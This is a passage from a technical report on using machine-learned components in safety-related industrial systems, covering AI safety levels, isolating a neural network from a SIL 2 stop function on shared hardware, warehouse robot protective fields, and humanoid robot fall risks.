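The component itself receives an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. AISL 1 is for a component that has been assigned SIL 1, and the other three are for components with no SIL. The guidelines prohibit giving a learned component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. A company first decides whether it needs a full SIL assessment. It can skip this if an existing risk assessment has shown the plant to be safe, or if independent safety-related systems of proven reliability ensure safety even when the component is wrong. It then looks up the level in a table, of which this is a simplified version:

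| Worst result of a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms each decision | Output only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing medical attention, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage below ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
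| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An external safety mechanism lowers the level by one step if it runs continuously and was designed on the basis of a SIL assessment. An independent safety-related system has a larger effect, because the company may take it into account when choosing the row. If this system prevents all injury and direct damage, the component goes in the bottom row. AISL 0 still requires ordinary quality control, while AISL 0.1 and 0.2 have specific requirements for data, testing and maintenance.

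In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a reinforcement-learning system recommends operating settings to improve production. An operator decides whether to use them, an external mechanism checks them, and an independent emergency shutdown system protects the plant. The reinforcement-learning component is assigned no SIL and an AISL between 0 and 0.2, but according to the guidelines, similar systems may need different assignments.

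The Yokkaichi controller matched this example in March 2021, when an operator still made the final decision. The government's summary does not give the controller's level. When the controller took direct control in 2022, it moved from the right-hand column of the table to the left. That move would change the result from 0.1 to a full SIL assessment if the independent systems left a possibility of scratches or slight damage, but the level would stay at 0 if they left no possibility of harm. Whether it was acceptable to remove the operator therefore depended on the shutdown equipment, which the companies have published the least about.

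Another limitation of the table is that it grades wrong outputs only by severity and treats their frequency as high in every case. The controller could therefore stay at AISL 0 while demands on the vessel's trip rose from 0.05 to 3.4 a year, an increase that would require the engineers to reconsider the trip under IEC 61508. They still need to calculate the demand rate, even if the controller gets a good grade under the guidelines.

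The guidelines advise companies to update the model whenever equipment or operating procedures change, whereas Yokogawa presents the model's continued use after such changes as proof of its robustness. Retraining restarts the count of operating hours, but without it the plant is controlled by a model trained before the changes. ENEOS Materials could reduce this latter problem by repeating the simulator tests and a period of operator review after each major shutdown, and retraining the model only if it performed worse.

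## A neural network and a safety function on one computer

The pressure vessel's trip has its own logic unit, separate from the computer that runs the learned controller. Makers of robots and other machines often want to put both jobs on one computer, which saves money, weight and wiring. For example, a neural network might read camera images and move a robot arm that loads metal castings into a machine tool. On the same computer, a SIL 2 safety function reads a laser scanner 25 times a second and cuts power to the motors when somebody comes too close.

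The computer's main processor has several cores, each of which can run a program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the network's arithmetic and shares memory with the processor. The network belongs to the control system because nobody relies on it for safety, but it could still overwrite the stop function's data or slow the function down.

### The rule for mixed software

If software carries out both safety and non-safety functions, clause 7.4.2.8 of IEC 61508-3 (2010) requires designers to treat all of it as safety-related unless their design ensures that failures of the non-safety part cannot adversely affect the safety functions. Under clause 7.4.2.9, if the safety functions have different SILs, all the software takes the highest level unless the design shows adequate independence between those functions. The 61508 Association (2023) restates both rules in a guide for assessors.

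By default, the arm's network, the camera software, the GPU driver and the operating system would all have to meet the requirements for SIL 2. Those requirements assume a specification that nobody can write for a trained network, so the design depends on showing separation from the safety function. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) describes a comparable rule in aviation, where without partitioning even minor applications need certification to the level of the most critical one.

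The Association's guide tells assessors to look for separate memory, processor time, inputs, outputs and operating system data structures. Designers must document evidence either that the two parts are completely independent or that any violation of independence is controlled. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), which cites clause 7.4.2.9, says both must be demonstrated. The guide's reading is more useful to the arm's designers because some kinds of interference are easier to detect than to prevent.

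Software separation is not enough. Morikawa and Matsubara point to clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 2, which requires sufficient independence at the level of the whole system, so designers must also ask whether an electrical fault in the GPU could disable the processor. If the network could disable the stop function, the control system would no longer meet Part 1's conditions for not being designated a safety-related system.

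### Annex F in order

Annex F of Part 3 describes techniques for achieving non-interference between software elements on a single computer. It is informative, so designers may use other methods. The 2025 voting draft from IEC keeps the annex and lists its topics in an order that also works as a procedure for the arm:

1. Engineers define what interference means. Spatial separation means that one element cannot change another's data. Temporal separation means that one element cannot make another malfunction by taking its processor time or blocking a resource that both use.
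2. They look for every possible cause of interference. The arm's network might write to the wrong memory address, occupy a core for too long, hold on to the connection to the motor drives or crash the operating system.
3. They choose measures against each spatial cause, such as memory protection.
4. They choose measures against each temporal cause, such as a fixed schedule.
5. They examine the supporting software that enforces the separation. If the stop function relies on an operating system to keep the network out of its memory, a fault in that operating system can defeat the protection, so it needs development to SIL 2 as well. The 2010 edition from IEC expressly includes operating systems and firmware in safety-related software.
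6. They check how modules within a program depend on one another. A module that receives only the values it needs is easier to separate than one that reads and writes variables belonging to the whole program.

The third edition will update these techniques and add guidance on chips that combine many components, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

### Memory protection and hypervisors

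A memory protection unit checks each memory access by a processor core. Designers divide the memory into regions and set permissions for each, and an access that violates them halts the program responsible. The distance at which the arm must stop could be stored in a region that the network's program is not permitted to write to.

*Using an MPU to Enforce Spatial Separation* (2020), a white paper from WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, which sells a safety-certified operating system, describes a weakness of this method when both programs run on one core. Designers can reserve the processor's privileged mode for the safety code, but interrupt handlers, the short routines that respond to devices, always run in that mode too. A faulty handler for the camera could therefore overwrite the stopping distance. The memory protection unit also doesn't protect against faults in a shared clock or power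 supply.

Cameras and GPUs can also interfere with the stop function, because they can transfer data to and from memory without going through a processor core. The core's protection unit does not check these transfers, which are called direct memory access. If a driver gave the GPU a wrong address, the GPU could write its results into the stop function's memory. Designers therefore also need an input-output memory management unit to check the devices' memory accesses. On Linux, the driver is itself a hazard, since it normally runs inside the kernel, the central part of the operating system, and has access to the kernel's data. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety applications, lists ways in which parts of the kernel can interfere with one another.

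A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, offers stronger separation. It divides the computer into partitions, each with its own memory, cores and devices. The network could run under Linux in one partition and the stop function under a small certified operating system in another, so the stop function would continue if Linux crashed. TR 5469 mentions this kind of segregation under usage level D. But partitions still share caches, internal connections and memory chips, as *AXI-REALM* (2025) notes, so a program in one can affect the timing of a program in another without touching its data.

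### Fixed schedules and time limits

For temporal separation, standards including IEC 61508 recommend techniques such as fixed cyclic schedules, fixed priorities, execution-time monitoring and analysis of the longest time a program can take, according to *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022).

The arm's scanner delivers a new scan every 40 milliseconds (ms). A fixed schedule might give the stop function the first 25 ms of each cycle and the network's program the rest. If the network's program has not finished by the end of its slot, the operating system suspends it. The schedule works only if the stop function never needs more than 25 ms, including time spent waiting for memory.

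The schedule also covers only the processor. The network's program sends work to the GPU, which continues it after the program's slot has ended. The GPU may then be reading gigabytes of data from the shared memory while the stop function is processing a scan.

Designers can catch the resulting delays with a watchdog, a timer outside the computer that cuts the motor power unless the stop function reports to it before each deadline. The watchdog would control a violation of independence instead of preventing it. It could not detect a corrupted stopping distance if the stop function still finished on time. To detect that error, the function might keep a second copy of the distance and compare the two on every scan.

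| Measure | What it prevents on the arm | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection unit | The network's program overwrites the stopping distance | Interrupt handlers, direct memory access, timing |
| Input-output memory management unit | The camera or GPU writes to the wrong memory | Timing, mistakes in its own settings |
| Hypervisor | A Linux crash takes the stop function with it | Memory traffic, shared caches, heat, power, its own faults |
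| Fixed schedule | The network takes the stop function's processor time | GPU work that continues during the stop function's slot |
| External watchdog | The arm keeps moving when the stop function is late or dead | A wrong result delivered on time |

### A language model beside four robot tasks

Neural networks put particular strain on the shared memory. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured the effect on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer with 20 processor cores and a GPU that share 128 GB of memory. They ran four routine tasks on the processor: mapping obstacles, finding neighbouring points in a scan, estimating distances from two cameras and searching a robot's stored records. A large language model generated text on the GPU.

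The four tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did without the language model. In the same test on a server whose GPU has its own memory, they did not slow down.

A language model reads nearly all its weights from memory for each token, or fragment of text, it produces. One of the smaller models in the study read about 15 GB per token in around 70 ms, a rate of 205 to 220 GB/s on a computer whose memory can deliver at most 273 GB/s. The GPU keeps thousands of memory requests in progress at once, and the processor's few requests wait among them. While the GPU streamed data, the processor's average read time rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds. A sequence of calculations that did not use the memory ran at its normal speed.

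A safety function therefore slows down according to how much of its time it spends waiting for memory. If it makes one read at a time, and m is the share of its time that it spends waiting when it runs alone, then:

slowdown = 1 + m × (284 ÷ 126 − 1) ≈ 1 + 1.25m

A stop function that takes 20 ms when running alone and spends half of that time waiting (m = 0.5) would slow down by a factor of 1.63, to about 33 ms. It would miss a 40 ms deadline only if m exceeded 0.8. A simple function that compares a few scanner readings with a fixed distance can keep its data in a private cache, a small fast memory beside the core, so m stays close to zero. A function that processes images may slow down more than the formula predicts because it needs a lot of data quickly. One program that could read 30 GB a second when running alone read only 6.6 GB a second beside the language model.

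### How late the stop could be

Suppose the arm's stop function builds a detailed map from each scan. It takes 20 ms when it runs alone and should finish within the 40 ms before the next scan arrives. The table applies Zhang and Ma's two slowdown figures to this function. The longest response includes the wait for the next scan after somebody steps into the area, and the last column assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

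| Condition | Time per scan | Longest response | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function alone | 20 ms | 60 ms | 10 cm |
| 1.7 times slower | 34 ms | 74 ms | 12 cm |
| 2.5 times slower, always takes the newest scan | 50 ms | 140 ms | 22 cm |
| 2.5 times slower, takes every scan in order | 50 ms | About 2.5 seconds after 10 seconds of load, and rising | 4 m |

In the last row, the function falls another 10 ms behind with every scan. The 250th scan arrives at 10 seconds, and the function finishes it at 12.5 seconds. The slowdown is the same as in the row above, but a small choice in the program increases the delay from 80 ms to more than two seconds.

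The third row would be acceptable if the designers had allowed for it by starting the stop 12 cm earlier. But to do that they need to know the longest possible response time, and the slowdowns in the table are measurements with particular models, not upper limits. A watchdog would protect the person in either case, but at 2.5 times the normal processing time it would also stop the arm on the first scan, so the arm could not work while the network was running.

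Simple limits on the GPU did not help much. Reducing the active GPU units from 48 to 8, the minimum, barely relieved the processor. Even with the language model paused whenever a robot task was running, the worst task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines in one set of tests, because the pause took effect only after the current pass through the network ended.

Zhang and Ma's own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into layers and releases them a few at a time. It calculates how much data the GPU may read while each task is running:

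allowance = (deadline − time alone) ÷ delay per gigabyte

The GPU reads 210 GB a second, or 10.5 GB during the arm's slowest scan of 50 ms. This adds 30 ms to the scan, or about 2.9 ms per gigabyte, so the 20 ms to spare allows the GPU to read about 7 GB per scan, less than half of what the model needs for one token.

Zhang and Ma set a target of at most 2% missed deadlines, and Ripple met it in all four combinations of workloads. They describe it as a proof of concept for tasks with a declared tolerance for misses, and a SIL 2 function has very little tolerance for them. If somebody approached the arm once a day and 2% of stops came dangerously late, a dangerous failure would occur every 50 days on average. That is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 800 times the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. If a watchdog stopped the arm at every missed deadline, the arm would stop every two seconds on average.

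Relying on such a scheduler would also enlarge the safety-related software. Ripple has about 16,000 lines of Python, part of it inside the program that runs the language model. If the stop function met its deadlines only because of the scheduler, the designers would have to develop all of that code to SIL 2.

### Partitions, caches and heat

Interference is much milder with a lighter load. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a hypervisor on a four-core robot computer that controlled a six-jointed arm 1,000 times a second. A robot company's ordinary mix of software ran beside the control program. Each recording lasted ten minutes.

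| Timing of the control cycle | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.6 microseconds | 1.95 microseconds |
| Cycles more than 50 microseconds early or late | 2.04% | None |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 microseconds | 32.8 microseconds |
| Missed cycles | None | None |

The partitions clearly made the timing more regular, although even the worst deviation without them was less than a third of a cycle. The computer had 4 GB of memory, too little for the language model that slowed the DGX Spark, so the experiment doesn't show that a hypervisor would protect the arm's stop function from a network of that size. Ten minutes is also too short to learn much about rare events. By the method used for the pressure vessel, ten minutes without a late cycle supports only a claim of fewer than 18 late cycles an hour. SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in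 a million hours, so engineers have to base their argument about the worst case on the design.

Some processors let designers divide the shared cache, so that the network cannot push out the stop function's data. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested this feature on three boards, one of them an NVIDIA Orin. The feature can split the cache shared by a group of cores into up to four parts. Dividing the cache was effective, but how well it protected a program depended strongly on what the other programs were doing and how intensively. The results were also affected by the way processors fetch data before a program needs it and can send large writes past the shared cache.

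The two programs can affect each other through heat and power even when neither touches the other's memory or cache. A small computer lowers its clock speed when it gets hot, following rules that Zhang and Ma describe as a black box. If running the network heated the chip until its clock ran at half speed, a stop function that normally spent 20 ms on calculation would need 40 ms. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes experiments with several neural networks on one GPU, which the researchers repeated on a larger board so that power consumption would no longer limit them. On that board, ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, caused no interference between processes because it left much of the GPU idle.

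These results mean that a timing argument is specific to the network that engineers tested. Retraining that changes only the values of the weights should have little effect on memory traffic. A larger network, a new GPU driver or a second camera could change that traffic considerably, and the engineers would then have to repeat their tests and analysis of the stop function, even though its code had not changed.

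### When the stop function uses the network's output

All these measures help the stop function run correctly, but they do not protect it from wrong input. The arm's designers may be tempted to let the network distinguish people from the trolleys that bring castings, so that the arm need not stop for a trolley. If the network then mistakes a crouching person for a trolley, the stop function will receive the wrong classification intact and on time, even with perfect memory partitioning, and the arm will keep moving.

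What matters is which way the network can influence the decision.

| Use of the network's output | If the network misses a person | If it reports a person who is not there |
|---|---|---|
| None: the stop function relies on its own scanner | The scanner stops the arm | No effect |
| As an additional reason to stop | The scanner stops the arm | The arm stops unnecessarily |
| As permission to keep moving | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops unnecessarily |

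In the last row, the network is part of the safety function, so it needs SIL 2 whichever partition it runs in. In the middle row, it can only add stops. The designers may allow this if they take no credit for the extra detections and a sudden stop is not itself dangerous, as it might be if the arm were holding a heavy casting in a weak grip.

*How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, an article by the software testing tool maker LDRA, advises developers to treat data from a learned component as potentially tainted and check it before use. Range checks are the simplest. If the network reports the distance to the nearest person, the stop function can reject negative values and values beyond the end of the room. It can also reject a reading that changes by more than 6.4 cm between scans, the distance a person covers in 40 ms at 1.6 metres a second.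 Neither check would catch a network that steadily reports 3 metres while the person stands half a metre away.

Checks on messages have a similar limit. Yen and colleagues protect every message between partitions with a checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp. The receiver can then detect corrupted, repeated, lost and late messages, and a persistent fault leads to a safe stop. But the checksum is calculated from whatever the network produced, so a message with a wrong distance still has a valid checksum.

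If the two programs must share data, a one-way interface is safer than memory that both can write to. The stop function can send the network a copy of each scan, which may help the network plan around people. The stop function must not wait for the network to collect the copy, or a crashed network could block it. This arrangement prevents the network from interfering with the stop function as long as the stop function doesn't need any data from the network.

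Giving the stop function its own scanner, preferably with its own connection, removes the dependence. If the scans must pass through the neural network's Linux partition, the scanner and the stop function can use end-to-end message checks, and the stop function can halt the arm when valid scans stop arriving. Engineers call this a black channel because they assume nothing about the equipment in between. Gofore reports that the third edition of IEC 61508 will add this approach to the standard.

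The path to the motors needs the same care. In the design by Yen and colleagues, a separate safety partition directly controls the motor power, brakes and emergency stop circuits, so it can stop the arm whatever the main controller commands. An operator must confirm any restart. The safety partition still depends on the same chip and hypervisor as the rest of the system. Yen and colleagues have not yet tested the message checks by deliberately injecting faults.

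### One computer or two

The process industry has long faced this choice. Guidance on combined control and safety systems from the 61508 Association (2023) distinguishes air-gapped, interfaced, integrated and common designs. Air-gapped systems have separate processors, networks, input and output modules and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. Interfaced systems add a simple data link. The arm's single computer is at the opposite end of the range from an air-gapped system.

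Using one computer has advantages besides saving the price of a second. Yen and colleagues argue that as robots gain sensors and accelerators, separate computers bring more wiring and more points of failure. A shared computer can also give the safety function quick access to detailed sensor data. A company that makes thousands of identical machines can spread the cost of a difficult separation argument over all of them.

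A second computer, however, removes most of the causes of interference. The network cannot overwrite memory it has no connection to, and its GPU cannot delay the other computer's memory reads or slow that computer's processor by heating it. WITTENSTEIN's white paper calls separate processors ideal for demonstrating spatial separation, but says the extra cost and complexity may rule them out for some products. The designers can also replace the network, its driver or the whole GPU without repeating the timing analysis of the stop function. A company that expects to update its network every few months might save more this way than it spent on the second computer.

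A GPU with its own memory partly solves the problem. It eliminated the slowdown in Zhang and Ma's server test, but the network's program would still run on the same processor as the stop function, and the GPU's driver would still need to be confined.

For the arm, the second computer can be a small safety controller, which many machines already have for their emergency stop buttons, if the stop function only compares scanner readings with a fixed distance. The designers still have to examine what the two computers share, such as a power supply or, as with the fired heater, a sensor. If they insist on one computer, the most defensible design has a stop function small enough to fit in a core's private cache, a separate scanner for that function, and an external watchdog that cuts the motor power when the function runs late. This design can tolerate heavy memory use by the network, but the arm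 will sometimes stop for no visible reason. The case for sharing a computer weakens as the stop function has to interpret more sensor data, because it then relies more on the memory it shares with the network.

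## Warehouse robots that can stop safely and humanoid robots that cannot

The robot arm in the previous section needs only a simple stop function, because cutting the motor power makes it safe. A wheeled warehouse robot can also stop safely, because once its brakes are on, it stands still and people can walk past it, whatever its navigation software is doing. A walking robot may fall over when its motors lose power, so the software that keeps it upright may be part of the safety-related system.

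### The MiR1200 and its laser scanners

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes the MiR1200 Pallet Jack, a driverless truck that carries up to 1,200 kg at up to 1.5 metres a second. MiR advertises machine learning that recognises and locates pallets, including shrink-wrapped ones. Other makers use learned vision to navigate. ABB's T702 can navigate by AI-powered visual SLAM, which builds a map from camera images and works out the robot's position on it. ABB's *Compact, agile and connected* lists the same robot as having a redundant safety PLC, an industrial computer built to run safety functions.

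The MiR1200 has the same division. According to MiR (2025), three safety laser scanners detect people on all sides. Each scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane and calculates distances from how long the reflections take to return. If anything enters the protective field, the area around the robot that must be clear for it to stop in time, the safety equipment stops the robot without using the cameras.

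The safety PLC and the scanners also have their own configuration. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists seven checksums, one for the PLC and two for each scanner, which change if anyone modifies the settings. After installing a new pallet-recognition model, a technician can therefore use the checksums to confirm that the protective fields have not changed, but not that they suit the building.

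### Personnel detection and performance levels

These machines fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, whose current edition (ISO, 2023) also covers autonomous mobile robots. It requires the truck to detect people across the full width of the truck and its load in every direction of travel. The test objects are a cylinder 20 cm in diameter lying across the path, which represents a person on the floor, and an upright cylinder 7 cm in diameter, which represents a leg. To detect the lying cylinder, the scanner's plane has to be less than 20 cm above the floor.

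Personnel detection must reach performance level (PL) d. Performance levels run from a to e and come from ISO 13849, a machinery standard whose origins predate IEC 61508. IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, uses SILs instead, and designers may choose either standard (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*). PLs and SILs both measure dangerous failures per hour, so they are easy to compare.

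| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL a has no corresponding SIL because its failure rates are above the 10⁻⁵ limit that also applies to undesignated control systems. The requirements cover hardware structure as well as failure rate. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering society IEEE, states that the highest-risk functions of industrial robots usually require PL d with a specified hardware structure, or SIL 2 with hardware that still works after one fault.

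At the highest dangerous failure rate that PL d allows, personnel detection on one robot would fail dangerously once in 114 years on average. In a fleet of 100 robots running continuously, this would happen about every 14 months. The failure would injure someone only if a person were in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

A robot must be able to stop as well as detect a person. TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the control system of a driverless truck must also safely control speed, steering, load and stability, and that the performance level of each safety function depends on the hazards listed in an annex to the standard.

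### Calculating the protective field

The field has to be long enough for the robot to stop before it reaches a person standing at the far edge:

field length = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + margin

Suppose the scanner, PLC and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to react, the loaded robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, and the designers add a 20 cm margin. These values are illustrative, not MiR's.

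| Speed | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Margin | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.48 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 0.20 m | 1.78 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 0.20 m | 2.80 m |

Nothing in the formula comes from the learned software. The navigation network could mistake a person for an open aisle and command full speed towards them, and the robot would still stop 20 cm short. The designers don't need to know how often the network makes this mistake, because the calculation assumes the robot is heading for someone.

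Speed is the one input that the network could change, so the safety equipment has to limit it. If a fault let the robot reach 2 m/s with a field designed for 1.5 m/s, the robot would hit the person at about 1.3 m/s. MiR's *Operating the tiller* describes a safety function of this kind for driving the MiR1200 manually. The function, called "creep speed", limits the robot to 0.12 m/s when somebody controls it with the tiller, its steering handle, in the home position.

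Robots often use shorter protective fields at low speed so that they can work in narrow spaces. The safety controller must therefore choose the field from its own measurement of speed. If the navigation software selected a 0.48 m field while the robot was travelling at 1.5 m/s, the robot would hit a person at almost full speed. The field must also be wide enough for the sharpest turn the robot can make, since the network might command a turn that swings a corner of the load into someone standing beside the robot.

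The braking distance also depends on the floor. MiR specifies a clean, dry floor, and no slope at the rated load. If spilt oil halved the deceleration, the robot would reach the person at about 1 m/s even if every component of the safety system worked.

The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 1.8 seconds, and in that time somebody walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.9 metres. A field 4.7 metres long would allow for this, but the robot would then stop for almost everyone in the building. It is more reasonable to expect people to avoid a robot that is visibly braking.

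If somebody steps out from behind a rack one metre in front of the robot, it will still be moving at 1.1 m/s when it reaches them. The learned software affects this risk because it determines how often the robot passes blind corners and how close to the racks it drives. A speed limit of 1 m/s would prevent the collision. But if the robot slows down only where its map shows a blind corner, the limit depends on the learned software locating the robot correctly. The designers could apply the lower limit everywhere, or mark the corners with something that the safety controller can detect without the learned software.

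### Hazards outside the scanner's plane

MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors and cover a single plane. At other heights, only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors might detect an obstacle. The robot cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets and may drive into them. MiR also warns that the robot may miss transparent, glossy and reflective materials.

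The load can extend beyond the protective field too. If a pallet is larger than the scanner configuration allows for, the fields are inadequate and the load may hit people, according to MiR's *Pallet and payload specifications*. A person standing just outside the field would not trigger a stop, and the edge of a wide load could strike them at 1.5 m/s. Learned pallet recognition might accept such a pallet, which is one way it can make the scanners ineffective without changing their settings.

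The table gives protection for each case that does not rely on learned software.

| Hazard | Why the scanner does not prevent it | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raised forklift forks | They are above the plane | Keep parked forklifts out of the robot's area |
| A worker on a stepladder | Only the ladder's thin rails cross the plane | Close the aisle to robots during the work |
| The edge of a loading dock | There is nothing to reflect the beam | A kerb high enough to stop the wheels |
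| A load wider than the configured pallet | It extends beyond the field | Allow only one pallet size, or put a fixed frame at the pick-up point |
| A person stepping out from behind a rack | The robot has too little distance to stop | A lower speed limit, or barriers at the corner |

Without these measures, the cameras and their software may be the only automatic protection. Often nobody decides this. For example, the cameras steer the robot around forklift forks for months, and the staff stop clearing the forks away. The site then relies on the learned software for risk reduction, although no engineer has assessed it for that purpose.

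Suppose a robot relies on software to avoid falling off a dock edge that it passes 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year. To keep falls to at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, the software could misjudge the robot's position on at most one pass in about 208,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take over 600,000 passes without a fall, or 34 years for one robot. A kerb along the edge costs less and does not need retesting when the software is retrained.

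### Why a walking robot is different

Prather and Keller found that the average humanoid robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Most have hard coverings of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Removing the power and locking the joints is a conventional safe state for a fixed robot arm, but a humanoid with locked joints may topple because its pose is generally unstable.

If a rigid robot of average height starts to fall from a tilt of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 25 km/h. It could hit anyone within 1.6 metres. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple instead, but it could still trap a small child.

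Distance protects people from a falling humanoid, but not when they have to work beside it. If the robot walks at 1 m/s and its safety system takes 0.3 seconds to cut the power, a person standing still has to be about 2.1 metres away, allowing for the robot's height and a 20 cm margin. That is not much more than the pallet truck needs, but the truck can also stop safely with someone standing beside it. A humanoid cannot safely lose power at any point while handing a box to a worker. A flat battery or a crashed balance controller could also make it fall, even if no safety system had intervened.

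Machinery under wireless control normally stops when it loses its signal, and Lundteigen lists this among the European requirements. On Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, this precaution created a new hazard. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that an early Digit had an external safety controller and fell whenever communication with the controller failed.

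### A controlled stop and a learned human detector

Agility then put a safety PLC inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has stopped, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. The power stays on until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC supports functions up to PL d. Agility still judged that this was not enough to protect people nearby and kept the robots behind barriers.

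The PLC can command a stop very reliably, but something else has to keep the robot balanced while it stops. On Digit, balancing involves a whole-body controller that Agility refined by reinforcement learning in simulation, as NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes. Unless a separate balance controller takes over, the stop can be no more reliable than this learned controller.

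Suppose a humanoid robot makes ten protective stops a day and falls during one in 10,000 of them. It would fall about once every 2.7 years, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is only in the PL a range. To reach PL d, it could fall at most once in about 417,000 stops. Showing this by the method used for the pressure vessel would take about 1.25 million stops without a fall, with realistic loads and floors.

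In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people and can respond by stopping or sitting down (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Sitting makes the robot lower and harder to tip over, but it has to stay balanced until it is seated.

Digit 5 uses AI to detect people for the protective stop, a task in which the pallet truck's learned software has no role. This use of AI would fall under usage level A1 in TR 5469. The detection runs on an NVIDIA safety computing platform. Agility favours measuring how well such models perform and monitoring them in service, and it is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440.

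By September 2026 the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if those hours included no dangerous fall, they would support a claimed rate of dangerous falls no lower than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, also in the PL a range. Earlier models, working behind barriers, produced much of that experience, so it is weak evidence of how the new robot will behave when somebody bumps into it.

### The draft of ISO 25785-1

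ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO cited these gaps as its reason for proposing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robots may have any number of legs or wheels, but they must work where the public has no access or only restricted access. A second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

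ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker that belongs to the working group. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that ISO had announced no publication date and had published none of its five planned documents on humanoid and legged robots. The new European machinery rules will therefore take effect in January 2027, before the standard is published.

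Novanta describes the aim as defining safe outcomes without prescribing the technology. Manufacturers could then try different solutions, but they would still need a way to prove that a robot achieves the outcome. Prather and Keller note that balance functions have no standard test methods. They recommend developing these tests first, then setting minimum performance for each task and measuring stability while the robot works so that it can enter a safety mode before it falls.

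Prather and Keller also doubt that failures per hour are the right measure. A robot can fall on a wet floor with no broken component and no software fault. The result depends on what the robot was doing and on its surroundings, so they suggest borrowing from road-vehicle safety, where engineers also analyse situations that a working system cannot handle.

### Whether the balance controller is safety-related

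Prather and Keller conclude that balance-related actions belong to the safety system. IEC 61508 leads to the same result when the robot could fall on someone. If the safety function is to bring a walking robot to a stable pose when somebody approaches, it depends on the balance controller as much as on the PLC, so the controller is part of the safety-related system and cannot be independent of it.

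The 10⁻⁵ limit causes a further difficulty, even if the robot never has to make a protective stop. Keeping the robot upright is a continuous function, like burner control. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, has spoken of putting 150 robots in a warehouse. If each fell at the lowest rate engineers may claim for an undesignated controller, the warehouse would have 13 falls a year. A company that found this unacceptable would have to develop the controller to a SIL or provide other protection.

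Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* argues that engineers should use AI only in functions without a safety role. One reason it gives is that AI's probability of error changes with operating conditions, as it does for the pressure vessel's controller. The maker of a pallet truck can follow this advice, but the maker of a humanoid with a learned balance controller can do so only if something else protects people from a fall.

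One option is to make the robot sit down before anybody comes within reach. Suppose it is standing still, takes 0.3 seconds to react and needs three seconds to sit. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 5.3 metres in that time. With the robot's height and a 20 cm margin added, it has to detect people about 7 metres away. If it then falls while sitting down, it hits nobody, so protection depends on detecting people reliably at that distance rather than on the learned balance controller. Such detection is difficult among racks, and in a busy warehouse the robot would spend much of the day sitting.

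Designers could instead add a conventional balance controller that takes over when the learned one fails. This backup would be safety-related, while the learned controller would only place demands on it. It would have to act very quickly. In a standard simplified model, the robot is a weight on top of a light leg, and the step it needs to regain its balance grows exponentially with time:

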